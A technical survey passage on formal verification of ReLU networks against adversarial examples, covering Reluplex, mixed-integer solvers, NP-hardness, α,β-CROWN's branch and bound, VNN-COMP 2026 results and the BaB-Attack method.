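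The test networks were 45 prototypes for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, each with 300 ReLUs. Splitting on about 10% of the ReLUs was often enough to settle the rest. Reluplex determines whether an adversarial example exists within a fixed radius, and binary search over the radius approximates the distance to the nearest one. For one input, it found an adversarial example within 0.05 and proved that there was none within 0.025. Larger radii took far longer; for another input, the proof took 6 seconds at radius 0.01 and about four hours at 0.1. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) extends Reluplex to convolutional networks, the usual design for images, and still describes the same mechanism of temporarily violating ReLU constraints and then repairing them.

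Katz and colleagues also tried the commercial mixed-integer solver Gurobi on eight simple queries. It solved three of them within four hours, while Reluplex solved all eight in at most 93 seconds each. But their mixed-integer encoding used one very large constant M in place of the bounds l and u. If M is 1,000, the relaxation allows a ReLU with input zero to output up to 500, compared with 0.6 in the example above. Tjeng and colleagues also used Gurobi but computed tight bounds first, and they found nearest adversarial examples 100 to 1,000 times faster than the published times for Reluplex. Much of Reluplex's early advantage was therefore probably due to the weak encoding used with Gurobi.

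### Measuring an attack and a defense against the optimum

Knowing the exact distance to the nearest adversarial example can show how much farther away an attack's example is. Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017), in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, used Reluplex to measure this gap for the Carlini–Wagner attack, a strong gradient method that minimizes the distance plus a penalty for not yet reaching the chosen wrong label. Their network classified handwritten digits with 97% accuracy and had three layers of 24 neurons. They tested ten images with all nine wrong labels for each, for 90 tasks in total. In each task, the attack supplied a first adversarial example, and binary search with Reluplex then found the distance to the nearest one with the chosen label to within 0.001.

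They repeated the tasks with the L1 norm, which adds up the changes to all pixels, and on a second version of the network, trained on PGD examples by the method of Mądry and colleagues. The table covers only the tasks that Reluplex finished.

| Network and norm | Tasks finished | Mean distance, attack | Mean distance, nearest example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, L∞ | 38 of 90 | 0.042 | 0.038 |
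| Adversarially trained, L∞ | 81 of 90 | 0.211 | 0.193 |
| Ordinary, L1 | 6 of 90 | 1.94 | 1.731 |
| Adversarially trained, L1 | 64 of 90 | 6.44 | 6.36 |

In the L∞ norm, the attack came within about 12% of the optimum on average, which Carlini and colleagues took as support for the view that gradient attacks are close to optimal. In many tasks, however, the nearest example was 30% or 40% closer than the one the attack found, because gradient descent had settled in a local minimum. Starting the attack with a small step toward the true optimum fixed this, but an attacker doesn't know that direction in advance, and random steps helped little.

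The 12% also comes from the easier tasks. On the ordinary network, the attack's mean distance was 0.042 for the 38 finished tasks and 0.063 for all 90, so it was about 0.078 for the unfinished ones. How far the attack was from the optimum on those tasks is unknown.

Comparing the two networks is more informative, because a defense can make attacks fail without removing the adversarial examples. On the 35 L∞ tasks that Reluplex finished for both networks, adversarial training increased the mean distance to the nearest example from 0.039 to 0.165, a factor of 4.2. No future attack can find closer examples on these tasks, because the distances are minimums over all inputs. The attack's shortfall was also about the same on both networks (12.3% and 11.2%), so the training had not just made this attack less effective. In 7 of the 35 tasks, however, the nearest example was closer after adversarial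 training, by 12.8% on average. These results are proven for 35 pairs of image and label on one tiny network, and they only suggest that the defense works elsewhere.

### Robust accuracy on larger networks

Tjeng and colleagues applied their mixed-integer solver, MIPVerify, to whole test sets and to networks with up to 107,496 ReLUs. For each image, the solver had 1,200 seconds to find an adversarial example or prove that none existed. The table converts their reported error rates to accuracies. The true robust accuracy lies between the values in the solver's two columns.

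| Network | ε | Accuracy under PGD | Solver, upper end | Solver, certified | Earlier certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, convolutional, trained with a provable bound | 0.1 | 95.89% | 95.62% | 95.62% | 94.18% |
| Digits, same design, trained for larger ε | 0.4 | 60.78% | 51.02% | 51.02% | 37.51% |
| Digits, two hidden layers, trained against PGD | 0.1 | 90.97% | 90.26% | 90.26% | 84.59% |
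| Digits, one hidden layer, trained with another provable bound | 0.1 | 88.49% | 85.64% | 69.19% | 65.23% |
| CIFAR-10, residual network | 8/255 | 23.48% | 22.71% | 22.40% | 21.48% |

In three of these rows the two ends of the range are equal, so the robust accuracy is known exactly. The solver found an adversarial example for every image on which PGD had found one, and for others as well. For the convolutional network, the difference was under one percentage point at ε = 0.1 but almost ten points at ε = 0.4. The network tested at ε = 0.4 misclassifies 26.13% of the unperturbed images. Among the images it classifies correctly that have adversarial examples, PGD missed about two in five.

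PGD most often failed to find an adversarial example when the nearest one was almost ε away. According to Tjeng and colleagues, this is because PGD succeeds only if it starts at a point from which the gradient leads to an adversarial example, and there are fewer such points when the adversarial examples lie only at the edge of the perturbation set. They warn that someone could make a network look robust under PGD by training it so that its adversarial examples lie just inside the radius.

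On small networks trained in the ordinary way, incomplete verifiers estimated the distance to the nearest adversarial example less accurately than attacks did. In the L∞ norm, the best distance they certified was less than half the true distance. But exact solvers don't always prove more than relaxations within a time limit. On the one-hidden-layer network in the table, an earlier relaxation-based verifier certified 372 images on which MIPVerify ran out of time.

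That network has only 500 ReLUs, yet the solver took an average of 312 seconds per image on it, compared with 15 seconds on the residual network with more than 100,000. Solve time depends largely on the number of unstable units and the number of rival classes that the solver can't rule out early. For example, two convolutional networks had 4,804 ReLUs each, but the solver took 3.5 seconds per image on the one with an average of 121 unstable units and 136 seconds on the one with 546.

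Tjeng and colleagues also took the one-hidden-layer network and set the smallest 80% of the weights in one layer and the smallest 25% in the other to zero. Certified accuracy rose from 69.19% to 81.74%, while the upper bound on robust accuracy fell slightly, from 85.64% to 84.97%. The change made the network much easier to verify, but the figures don't show that it became more robust.

### Why exact answers can take exponential time

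Katz and colleagues proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether some input to a ReLU network meets given linear conditions on its inputs and outputs. This is a strong reason to doubt that any algorithm can always avoid searching all 2^k on-off combinations of k unstable units.

A problem is in NP if someone can quickly check a proposed solution. Here the solution is a counterexample, which we check by running the network on it. This argument has a gap, because the real numbers in a counterexample may need unlimited digits. Sälzer and Lange pointed out the gap in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) and bounded the number of digits in the extended version, *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022). Wurm describes another way to close the gap, which is to guess which units are on and then solve a linear program, as the mixed-integer solver does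 for each complete setting of its variables.

NP-complete problems are also at least as hard as every other problem in NP. The usual way to show this for a new problem is to translate a problem already known to be that hard into it. One such problem is 3-SAT, where the task is to set variables to true or false so that every clause in a list is true. Each clause, such as "p or q or not r", contains three variables or their negations. The SAT ReLU benchmark in VNN-COMP 2026 turns such lists of clauses into networks with one hidden layer. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) explains the construction.

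Each variable becomes a network input between 0 (false) and 1 (true). Each clause becomes a ReLU that outputs 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true. For "p or q or not r", this unit is

ReLU(1 − p − q − (1 − r)) = ReLU(r − p − q).

The unit for the clause "p or q or not r" outputs 1 only when p and q are 0 and r is 1, the one setting that makes the clause false. If the inputs could only be 0 or 1, the formula would be satisfiable exactly when some input made all the clause units output 0.

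But the inputs can also be fractions. If every variable is 0.5, the three terms of any clause add up to 1.5, so every clause unit outputs zero, even for a formula that no true-or-false assignment satisfies. The network therefore also computes

x − ReLU(2x − 1)

for each variable x. This expression is zero at 0 and at 1 and positive in between, with a peak of 0.5 in the middle. Adding up these expressions and the outputs of the clause units gives a total that is never negative and reaches zero exactly when the formula is satisfiable. The total acts as a margin, with ties counted as errors, and the perturbation set is the cube of radius 0.5 around the point where every variable is 0.5.

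In this construction, the unit ReLU(2x − 1) is on when x is above 0.5 and off when x is below it, so its 0-1 variable in the mixed-integer program is the true-or-false variable of the original formula. A solver that could always find the right values of these variables quickly would therefore solve 3-SAT quickly. The problem is also hard for a gradient attack, because the added expressions push each input toward 0 or 1, whichever is nearer, and with n variables there are 2^n corners where the attack can get stuck.

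The construction also corrects a mistake by Katz and colleagues, who had used a different expression to force inputs close to 0 or 1. Every number between 0 and 1 satisfies their condition, so setting all variables to 0.5 would make every formula appear satisfiable. The theorem holds with the corrected expression, and Sälzer and Lange showed that the problem remains NP-hard even for networks with just one layer and simple specifications.

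### What NP-completeness means for real networks

Unless P = NP, which would mean that every problem in NP has a polynomial-time algorithm, no complete verifier can run in polynomial time on all networks. Under the same assumption, every polynomial-time attack must sometimes fail to find an adversarial example when one exists, because an attack that never failed would decide the same problem as the verifier.

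Complexity theory also suggests that proofs of robustness will remain harder to check than counterexamples. Certifying robustness is co-NP-complete, the counterpart of NP-complete for proving that no solution exists. Unless NP equals co-NP, some robust networks have no short proof of robustness.

These results concern the hardest cases, so they don't show that a particular trained network is hard to verify. For the convolutional digit network at ε = 0.1, MIPVerify settled over 95% of the test images without splitting on a single variable. NP-completeness also doesn't predict which networks will be easy to verify, as the slow verification of the 500-unit network shows.

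*Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) shows that the hardness of verification does not depend on carefully chosen weights. Even when all of a network's weights and constants receive small random noise, no sound and complete verifier has an expected running time that is polynomial in the network's size, the precision of its numbers and the inverse of the noise level for every starting network, unless randomized algorithms can solve all NP problems efficiently. This too is a result about the worst starting network, so it does not establish how hard it is to verify the networks that people actually train.

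The ACAS Xu queries that once took from seconds to days now have a limit of 116 seconds each in VNN-COMP. But α,β-CROWN left about 5% of 60,000 tasks undecided on the six image classifiers behind the hard benchmark of Ladner and colleagues. That verifier still uses the mixed-integer encoding for smaller networks, but for larger ones it relies on branch and bound, with bounds that take less computation and run on graphics processors.

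## The α,β-CROWN verifier: attacks and proofs inside one search

α,β-CROWN won both tracks of VNN-COMP 2026. It had also come first the year before, as Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. Xiangru Zhong and Huan Zhang of the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign lead the team that develops it. The program uses an attack to lower the upper bound on the margin and a relaxation to raise the lower bound, and it splits the problem into smaller parts until the sign of the minimum is clear.

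### One algorithm behind several verifiers

Some early verifiers extended the simplex method, others relied on logic solvers, and others refined interval bounds. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Lu and colleagues, 2020) showed that, despite these differences, many of them are forms of branch and bound. A preliminary version appeared in 2018.

They first add layers to the network so that it outputs a single number, which is positive exactly when the property holds. A minimum combines conditions joined by "and", and a maximum combines conditions joined by "or". For robustness the number is the margin. The search for the lowest value of this number then goes as follows:

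1. Pick a part of the problem and split it into smaller parts.
2. Compute a lower and an upper bound on the minimum within each new part.
3. Keep the lowest upper bound found so far, and discard every part whose lower bound is above it.
4. Repeat until the lowest remaining lower bound almost equals the best upper bound.

If only the sign of the minimum margin matters, the search can start with zero as its best upper bound. It then discards any part whose lower bound is positive, and stops with a counterexample if it finds an input with a negative margin. If it discards every part, the property holds.

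Only the lower bound needs a relaxation. Bunel and colleagues note that heuristic methods are sufficient for the upper bound, since any input in the part gives one. An attack such as PGD is one of these methods. A poor attack can make the search longer without affecting the correctness of a proof.

The table shows how four earlier verifiers fit this scheme. Here u is the largest input that a ReLU can receive.

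| Verifier | What it splits | How it computes lower bounds |
|---|---|---|
| Reluplex | a ReLU that it has repaired too often | linear program in which an unstable ReLU outputs at most u |
| Planet | ReLUs, without a rule for which comes first | linear program with a tighter limit on each ReLU |
| ReluVal | the range of one input coordinate | intervals whose ends are linear functions of the input |
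| Neurify | a ReLU, chosen with the help of gradients | linear program |

Reluplex already contains a kind of attack, because repeatedly repairing mismatched ReLUs amounts to searching for a counterexample. Planet (Ehlers, 2017) has no such search and returns a counterexample only after it has set every ReLU to on or off.

Once the methods had a common form, Bunel and colleagues could combine parts of different methods, and some of the new combinations ran almost 100 times faster than the previous state of the art. Splitting the input range worked very well for small networks with few inputs, such as the five-input ACAS Xu networks. For convolutional networks with many inputs, splitting on ReLUs worked better, provided the ReLUs were chosen well. Bunel and colleagues chose them by quickly estimating how much each possible split would raise the lower bound.

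### From a triangle to a linear bound

Planet's tighter limit on each ReLU is the triangle relaxation. Suppose the input z of a ReLU lies between l, which is negative, and u, which is positive. The graph of the ReLU runs flat from (l, 0) to (0, 0) and then rises to (u, u). The smallest convex region that contains this bent line is the triangle with those three corners. Three inequalities describe it:

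y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

The exact solvers of the previous section use the same triangle when they let a 0-1 variable take any value between 0 and 1. Reluplex replaces the third inequality with y ≤ u, which allows more input-output pairs that a ReLU cannot produce. On the small network at ε = 0.4, Reluplex's relaxation gives a lower bound of −0.6, no better than interval bounds, while the triangle gives −0.2.

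A linear program can compute that bound quickly for two ReLUs. For large networks, Bunel and colleagues identified solving linear programs as a bottleneck of branch and bound, because a search may need thousands of them. CROWN, the oldest component of α,β-CROWN, replaces the linear program with a calculation that takes little more compute than a few passes through the network. It works backward from the margin through the layers, replacing each unstable ReLU with a straight line that keeps the result a valid lower bound.

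For the small network at ε = 0.4, the sums x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 each lie between −0.8 and 0.8, so the upper side of each triangle is the line y = 0.4 + z/2. The margin subtracts the outputs of both units, so overestimating the outputs underestimates the margin. Substituting the two lines gives

m(x) ≥ 1 − (0.4 + (x1 + x2)/2) − (0.4 + (x1 − x2)/2) = 0.2 − x1.

The lowest value of 0.2 − x1 on the square is −0.2, at x1 = 0.4. No search is needed to find it, because a linear function on a box is lowest when each coordinate is at one end of its range. This bound is tighter than the interval bound of −0.6 because CROWN keeps the dependence on the input. Since x2 raises one sum as much as it lowers the other, it cancels out.

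### Tuning the slopes

If the margin adds the output of a ReLU instead of subtracting it, the calculation needs a line below the ReLU. Many lines qualify, since y ≥ αz holds for every slope α between 0 and 1. CROWN picks the slope by a fixed rule, whereas α-CROWN searches for the slope that gives the best bound.

The small network only subtracts its ReLUs, so it can't show the effect of α. This example instead uses a network with one input x between −1 and 1 and the margin 0.3 + ReLU(x) − x/2. Replacing the ReLU with αx gives the lower bound 0.3 + (α − 0.5)x. With α = 0 or α = 1, the bound falls to −0.2 on this range, so it doesn't prove that the margin is positive. With α = 0.5, x drops out and the bound is 0.3, which is the true minimum.

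A large network has a slope for every unstable ReLU, and each slope can affect many bounds in later layers. α-CROWN adjusts all the slopes together by gradient ascent to raise a lower bound on the margin. PGD also uses gradients, but it changes the input to reduce the margin itself. Both methods can get stuck or stop early without giving a wrong result, because any input in the perturbation set gives a valid upper bound on the minimum margin, and any permitted slopes give a valid lower bound.

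### A complete proof on the small network

Tuning can't raise the bound of −0.2 enough to prove robustness at ε = 0.4, so the verifier has to split the problem. It splits first on the unit that receives x1 + x2, and that unit then needs no relaxation in either part.

| Part | Linear lower bound on the margin | Lowest value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| whole square | 0.2 − x1 | −0.2 | split on the first unit |
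| first unit off | 0.6 − (x1 − x2)/2 | 0.2 | discard |
| first unit on | 0.6 − 1.5·x1 − 0.5·x2 | −0.2 | split on the second unit |
| first on, second on | 1 − 2·x1 | 0.2 | discard |
| first on, second off | 1 − x1 − x2 | 0.2 | discard |

The first split settles only one of the two parts. In the part with the first unit on, the bound is still −0.2, because the remaining triangle allows the second unit to output 0.4 at the corner (0.4, 0.4), where it actually outputs zero. After the second split, no part has a negative bound, so the network is robust at ε = 0.4. The lowest bound over all discarded parts is 0.2. PGD also reached a margin of 0.2, which matches this lower bound, so 0.2 is the true minimum.

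Two units have four on-off combinations, but the search ended with only three parts because the part with the first unit off didn't need another split. On large networks, branch and bound is useful only if it can discard most combinations in groups like this.

### Multipliers for the split conditions

Each split adds a condition, such as x1 + x2 ≤ 0 for the part with the first unit off. The calculation in the table ignored these conditions and minimized over the whole square. This didn't change the minimums, because each one occurs at some point that meets the conditions. In general, though, ignoring the conditions can make a split useless. *Closing the Loop* (2026), a work on verifying neural networks that control physical systems, explains that bound propagation treats each neuron independently and cannot pass a split condition to the rest of the network.

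A different perturbation set shows the problem. Let x1 change by up to 0.9 and x2 by up to 0.2, and consider the part of this rectangle where the first unit is on and the second is off. The margin there is 1 − x1 − x2. The lowest value of this expression over the whole rectangle is −0.1, at (0.9, 0.2). But x1 − x2 is 0.7 at that point, so the second unit is on, the point lies outside the part, and the violation the verifier found cannot occur.

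β-CROWN adds the condition to the bound with a multiplier β, which can be any number from zero up:

1 − x1 − x2 + β(x1 − x2).

Inside the part, x1 − x2 is never positive, so the added term never lifts the expression above the margin, and its minimum over the rectangle is a valid lower bound for the part. With β = 0, the bound is still −0.1. With β = 0.5 it rises to 0.25, and with β = 1 the expression becomes 1 − 2·x2, which is at least 0.6. The verifier can now discard the part. (The network does have adversarial examples in this rectangle, but they lie where both units are on.)

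This technique is Lagrangian relaxation, which replaces a condition with a penalty for violating it. The verifier tunes the multipliers β and the slopes α together by gradient ascent. Once the search has fixed every unstable ReLU in a part, the remaining problem is a linear program, and the best multipliers give its exact minimum. The search is therefore complete in exact arithmetic, like the mixed-integer solvers.

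β-CROWN is faster than those solvers. According to *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026), it computes bounds for thousands of parts at once as matrix multiplications on a graphics processor, instead of solving a linear program for each part. Linear-programming solvers run poorly on graphics processors because they usually work through a long sequence of steps that depend on earlier ones.

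Later additions to α,β-CROWN mostly tighten the bounds. Cutting planes are extra inequalities that link several ReLUs, whereas each triangle covers only one. The Clip-and-Verify method, introduced in 2025, removes regions of a part that it can already prove safe, then recomputes the ranges inside the network. Its developers told Kaulen and colleagues that it more than halved the problem size and total running time on one set of control problems. Another extension splits on functions other than the ReLU, such as the sigmoid and the sine.

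### Where attacks enter the search

α,β-CROWN runs PGD before it computes any proof. If PGD finds an adversarial example, the task is over. If not, the verifier tries bound propagation on the whole perturbation set, and it starts splitting only when that fails too.

PGD often finds an adversarial example for a non-robust input before branch and bound starts. *Learning Lookahead Lemmas for Neural Network Verification* (2026) tested α,β-CROWN on four benchmarks of image classifiers with 14.4 million to 31.6 million parameters. The opening PGD attack found every violation that the verifier reported. PGD may have missed others. If branch and bound missed them too, the verifier would have run out of time, and the task would count as undecided.

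The verifier can also use the relaxation to look for adversarial examples. Whenever a lower bound is negative, the relaxation reaches that value at some input, and the verifier can run the real network on that input. If the real network's margin is also negative, the input is an adversarial example and the search ends. Otherwise, the violation exists only in the relaxation, and the verifier splits again.

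In the proof at ε = 0.4, the relaxation gives the candidate point (0.4, 0) for the whole square and (0.4, 0.4) for the part with the first unit on. The real margin is 0.2 at both, so neither is an adversarial example. At ε = 0.6, the same calculation gives the linear bound −0.2 − x1, which is lowest at x1 = 0.6. One candidate is therefore (0.6, 0), where the real margin is −0.2, so this point is an adversarial example.

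The linear bound has the same slope everywhere, including in the flat region where PGD got stuck on this network, so it points toward larger x1 from any starting point. An attack can use this direction even if the relaxation is too loose for a proof.

Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Branch-and-Bound Tree Exploration for Neural Network Verification*, use the bounds to decide which part to examine next. They observe that a plain search takes the parts in the order in which it created them. Their tool, ABONN, gives each undecided part the score

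λ · (number of splits so far / number of ReLUs) + (1 − λ) · (its bound / the lowest bound),

where λ sets the balance between the two terms. A part with a very negative bound scores high because it is farther from being proved safe. A part that has gone through many splits scores high because its relaxation contains fewer impossible behaviors, so a bound that is still negative is more likely to reflect a real violation. ABONN mostly follows the high scores, but it adds a bonus for branches it has rarely visited, a technique from game-playing programs called Monte Carlo tree search.

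In the ABONN paper's example, the first split produces two parts with bounds of −2.52 and −2.65. A plain search splits both. ABONN goes to the second, finds a real counterexample one level further down, and saves two bound computations. On 552 problems from five networks, ABONN was up to 15.2 times faster than existing verifiers on handwritten digits and up to 24.7 times faster on CIFAR-10. The search order helps only when a counterexample exists, because on a robust input the verifier eventually has to discard every part in any order.

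For proofs, the choice of which ReLU to split matters more than the order in which the resulting parts are processed. *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* (2026) changes how α,β-CROWN makes this choice. It reports a separate count of proofs that required splitting, which excludes violations found by attack and proofs from bound propagation alone. With the existing rule, α,β-CROWN completed 411 such proofs on six networks. With the new rule, it completed 413, only two more, but was 15% to 24% faster on average, depending on the network.

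### Violations and proofs in the 2026 competition

Ladner and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN answered 3,164 of the 3,373 tasks in the regular track of VNN-COMP 2026, which had 24 benchmarks. The table compares α,β-CROWN with five other tools.

| Tool | Main methods | Violations found | Proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | PGD, then bound propagation and splitting | 1,182 | 1,982 |
| vibecheck | several relaxations, slope tuning, splitting | 1,161 | 1,947 |
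| n2v | PGD, sets that enclose the network's outputs | 1,045 | 632 |
| Bright | bound propagation and splitting | 1,022 | 1,026 |
| SuperSimple | PGD, then bound propagation without splitting | 1,007 | 544 |
| SobolBox | sampling and optimization without gradients | 355 | none that are sound |

SuperSimple is the most informative comparison because it consists of the first two stages of α,β-CROWN without the third. Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University built it as a baseline to show how many tasks simple techniques can solve. It found 85% as many violations as α,β-CROWN but only 27% as many proofs. Similarly, the tools in the middle of the table have violation counts within about 15% of the winner's, but only a third to a half as many proofs.

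This suggests that finding the violations in these benchmarks is easier than completing the proofs, and that splitting, multipliers and graphics processors have mostly helped with proofs. The comparison is rough, however, partly because the organizers count 24 benchmarks for α,β-CROWN, 17 for SuperSimple and 11 each for Bright and SobolBox. SuperSimple also ran without a graphics processor, so the lack of splitting can't explain its whole shortfall in proofs. Bright, which did use one, completed almost twice as many proofs as SuperSimple and found about as many violations, despite running on fewer benchmarks.

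The choice of tasks also affects the counts. One benchmark, on reworded sentences, supplies 1,080 of the 3,373 tasks. For the CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet benchmarks, with 200 tasks each, the proposers removed images that plain CROWN could verify but kept some with known adversarial examples. Removing these easy proofs makes a tool without splitting look worse. For a benchmark of image transformers, its proposers removed easy proofs and also any image on which PGD succeeded within 1,000 restarts, so any remaining violations are hard to find.

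The counts also exclude violations that no tool found. α,β-CROWN has no credited answer on 209 tasks, and some of these networks may have adversarial examples that are as hard to find as the missing proofs. One benchmark in the contest, SoundnessBench, contains counterexamples deliberately hidden from PGD to test whether verifiers wrongly claim a proof.

SobolBox attacks a network without looking inside it. It found 355 violations, about a third as many as SuperSimple. Much of the difference may come from the benchmarks it skipped, which include the large image classifiers. Its sampling method stops working above 21,201 input values, whereas PGD needs only a gradient, which takes about as much computation as a few runs of the network, however many inputs there are.

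Another benchmark, ReluSplitter, takes a verification task and rewrites the network to compute exactly the same function with more unstable ReLUs. The adversarial examples depend only on the function, so they stay the same, as does the task's answer. But each additional unstable ReLU makes the relaxation looser and gives the verifier more cases to split, so the difficulty of a proof also depends on how the network is written.

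Vibecheck, by Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University, came second in both tracks. They built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, mostly using Claude Opus 4.8. The tool combines known techniques, such as slope tuning, mixed-integer programming and several ways of enclosing sets of outputs, with a branch-and-bound solver for graphics processors that they describe as "maybe new". It solved 3,108 tasks, 98% as many as α,β-CROWN, which has been developed through a series of research papers since 2018. The judges recorded no incorrect results for vibecheck and one for α,β-CROWN.

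The organizers checked vibecheck's 1,161 counterexamples by running the networks on them. Trusting its 1,947 proofs means trusting its AI-written code. No other tool produced a valid counterexample to any property it claimed to prove, which is some evidence that the proofs are correct.

### Network size and language models

The networks in the contest range from a few hundred parameters to 138 million in VGG-16, an image classifier from 2014. But parameter count is a poor guide to what verifiers can handle. Some VGG-16 tasks let the attacker change a single pixel, while others let it change all 150,528 input values. When only one pixel can change, most of the network's units may stay stable, so the proof can be easy even for a network this large.

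The two image transformers in the contest use the same basic design as current language models but have only 68,000 to 76,000 parameters. The α,β-CROWN team, which proposed the benchmark, limited them to two or three layers because larger networks would be too hard to verify. The two transformers classify about 60% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly, and the perturbation radius is only 1/255.

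One reason transformers are difficult to verify is that their attention layers multiply two quantities that depend on the input. A ReLU becomes linear once the verifier determines whether it is on or off, but no finite number of splits makes a product linear. For example, if p and q lie between −1 and 1, two valid linear lower bounds on their product are p + q − 1 and −p − q − 1. When p and q are zero, both bounds equal −1, although the product is zero. An attention layer adds up many such products, and the errors accumulate. Huang, Wei and colleagues address this problem in *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification* by using linear bounds with adjustable parameters for the attention products, much as α-CROWN uses lines with adjustable slopes.

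Memory is a second obstacle. Backward bound propagation has to store large matrices of coefficients as well as the network, and these can fill a graphics processor's memory even when the network alone would easily fit. The 2026 work on tensor parallelism cited above therefore spreads α,β-CROWN's computation over several processors.

A few groups have nevertheless tried to verify real language models, usually the smallest version of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019 with 124 million parameters. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) bounds a worst-case quantity in this model from both sides. Because the quantity is a maximum rather than a minimum, PGD supplies the lower bound and a verifier called CORA supplies the upper bound. CORA encloses the possible values at each layer in a zonotope, the set of points reached by starting at a center and adding fixed vectors, each multiplied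 by any number between −1 and 1. A linear layer turns one zonotope into another exactly. For a nonlinear layer, CORA uses a linear approximation and adds an interval large enough to cover the error.

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) tests whether GPT-2 still predicts the same next token (a word or word fragment) under small perturbations. On 50 samples at a radius of 0.002, the method certified 40%. This result is weaker than a proof because it appears to depend on a safety factor that enlarges the estimated error. With a factor of 1.5, the method certified 54% of the samples, but tests found unsound certificates. With a factor of 2.0, there were none in 450 checks on GPT-2 and a smaller model. Like a failed attack, this is evidence that the factor is large enough, but it does not prove that the factor always suffices.

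The developers of NeuralSAT, the fourth-placed tool in the contest, have also proposed ZonoGPT, a method for large GPT models. Attacks have no comparable size limit, since PGD needs only the gradients that anyone training a model already computes.

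## BaB-Attack: using a verifier to find adversarial examples that other attacks miss

α,β-CROWN splits a problem mainly to complete proofs. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *A Branch and Bound Framework for Stronger Adversarial Attacks of ReLU Networks*, used the same machinery to look for adversarial examples. Their program, BaB-Attack (BaB stands for branch and bound), is for inputs on which every ordinary attack has failed and no verifier has found a proof. Huan Zhang, the first author, is also one of the leaders of the α,β-CROWN team.

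### Searching over patterns of neurons

PGD uses only the gradient of the margin at its current point. On the small network at ε = 0.6, it therefore stays at (−0.3, 0.1), where both units are off and the gradient is zero, and misses the adversarial example at (0.6, 0). PGD also gets stuck at a local minimum, where every small step raises the margin. More steps don't help in either case, and more random starts help only if one of them lands where following the gradient leads to an adversarial example.

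BaB-Attack searches over the on-off patterns of the ReLUs instead. The network is linear within each pattern, so a linear program can find the lowest margin among the inputs that produce that pattern. The small network has four patterns.

| Pattern | Margin | Lowest margin at ε = 0.6 | Where it occurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| both units off | 1 | 1 | everywhere in the region |
| only the first on | 1 − x1 − x2 | −0.2 | (0.6, 0.6) |
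| only the second on | 1 − x1 + x2 | −0.2 | (0.6, −0.6) |
| both units on | 1 − 2·x1 | −0.2 | (0.6, 0) and the rest of the right-hand edge |

The failed PGD run never left the region in the first row. A search over patterns can go straight to the last row and solve for (0.6, 0), whatever the slope was at the start. But a network with N units has up to 2^N patterns, too many for an attack to try them all.

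### Beam search toward the lowest bounds

BaB-Attack uses the lower bounds that α,β-CROWN computes to narrow down which parts of the problem to search. It splits eight ReLUs at once, dividing one part into 2^8 = 256 smaller parts, and bounds them all together on a graphics processor. It drops every part with a positive bound, then picks a limited number of the rest at random and splits each on another eight ReLUs. Keeping only a limited number of parts at each level is called beam search.

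The chance of drawing a part with lower bound L is proportional to exp(−0.1·L), so parts with more negative bounds are more likely to be drawn. The preference is mild, since a part's bound has to be about 7 lower than another's to double its chance. On the small network, splitting on the first unit gives bounds of −0.8 with the unit on and −0.2 with it off, and the attack would draw these parts with probabilities of 51.5% and 48.5%.

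A verifier explores the same tree differently. To prove robustness, it has to discard every part, ideally after as few splits as possible. According to Zhang and colleagues, verifiers typically split the part with the worst bound first, which produces a wide, shallow tree. An adversarial example has one complete pattern, at the bottom of the tree, so an attack does better to go deep quickly and ignore most of the branches. This makes the attack incomplete, because the ignored branches may contain adversarial examples and a failed search doesn't prove that none exist. Going back to those branches would make the method complete in theory, but with thousands of neurons this would usually take far too long.

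BaB-Attack passes the most promising parts of the search tree to the mixed-integer solver Gurobi, so the beam search doesn't have to reach the bottom of the tree by itself. The 0-1 variables of the split ReLUs are already set, which makes Gurobi's problem much smaller than if it had started from the whole perturbation set.

### Learning from near-misses

BaB-Attack also keeps a pool of near-misses, inputs whose margin is positive but very small. The first ones come from PGD, and the verifier and Gurobi add more during the search. Running a near-miss through the network shows which units it turns on.

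BaB-Attack uses the pool in two ways. The first is "diving", which means fixing many variables at once. If a unit is on in every near-miss in the pool, BaB-Attack guesses that it is also on in the adversarial example, and fixes it before calling Gurobi. The second is a local search around a single near-miss. BaB-Attack keeps most units in the same state as in that near-miss, frees those whose states differ between near-misses, and uses Gurobi to search for the best setting of the freed units.

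A network with one input x between −1 and 1 shows how this differs from running PGD again. Let its margin be

m(x) = 0.1 + ReLU(x) − 3·ReLU(x − 0.6).

From any start between 0 and 0.6, gradient steps lead down toward zero, where the margin is 0.1, and the attack stalls. Suppose it leaves a near-miss at x = 0.05, with the first unit on and the second off. If the local search keeps the first unit on and frees the second, Gurobi also examines the case where both are on. The margin there is 1.9 − 2x, which falls to −0.1 at x = 1, so Gurobi finds an adversarial example on the far side of a ridge that gradient steps would not cross. (Random restarts would soon find it as well, because a fifth of the range lies beyond the ridge. An image has hundreds or thousands of input values, and the corresponding region can be a tiny fraction of the perturbation set.)

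Both techniques rely on adversarial examples resembling near-misses. If the second unit is off in every near-miss in the pool, the local search won't free it and diving will fix it in the wrong state.

### Results on the hard instances

Zhang and colleagues tested eight image classifiers on all 10,000 test images of their datasets. They first removed every image that ordinary attacks could break, using two strong forms of PGD with 1,000 steps and 500 restarts each, followed by AutoAttack. They then removed the images that α,β-CROWN could prove robust and called the rest "hard instances". On these they compared BaB-Attack with a mixed-integer attack, which gives the whole problem to Gurobi. Each attack had eight CPU cores and up to an hour per image, and BaB-Attack also used a GPU. The mixed-integer attack used bounds from α-CROWN, which are tighter than those in Tjeng and colleagues' original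 version.

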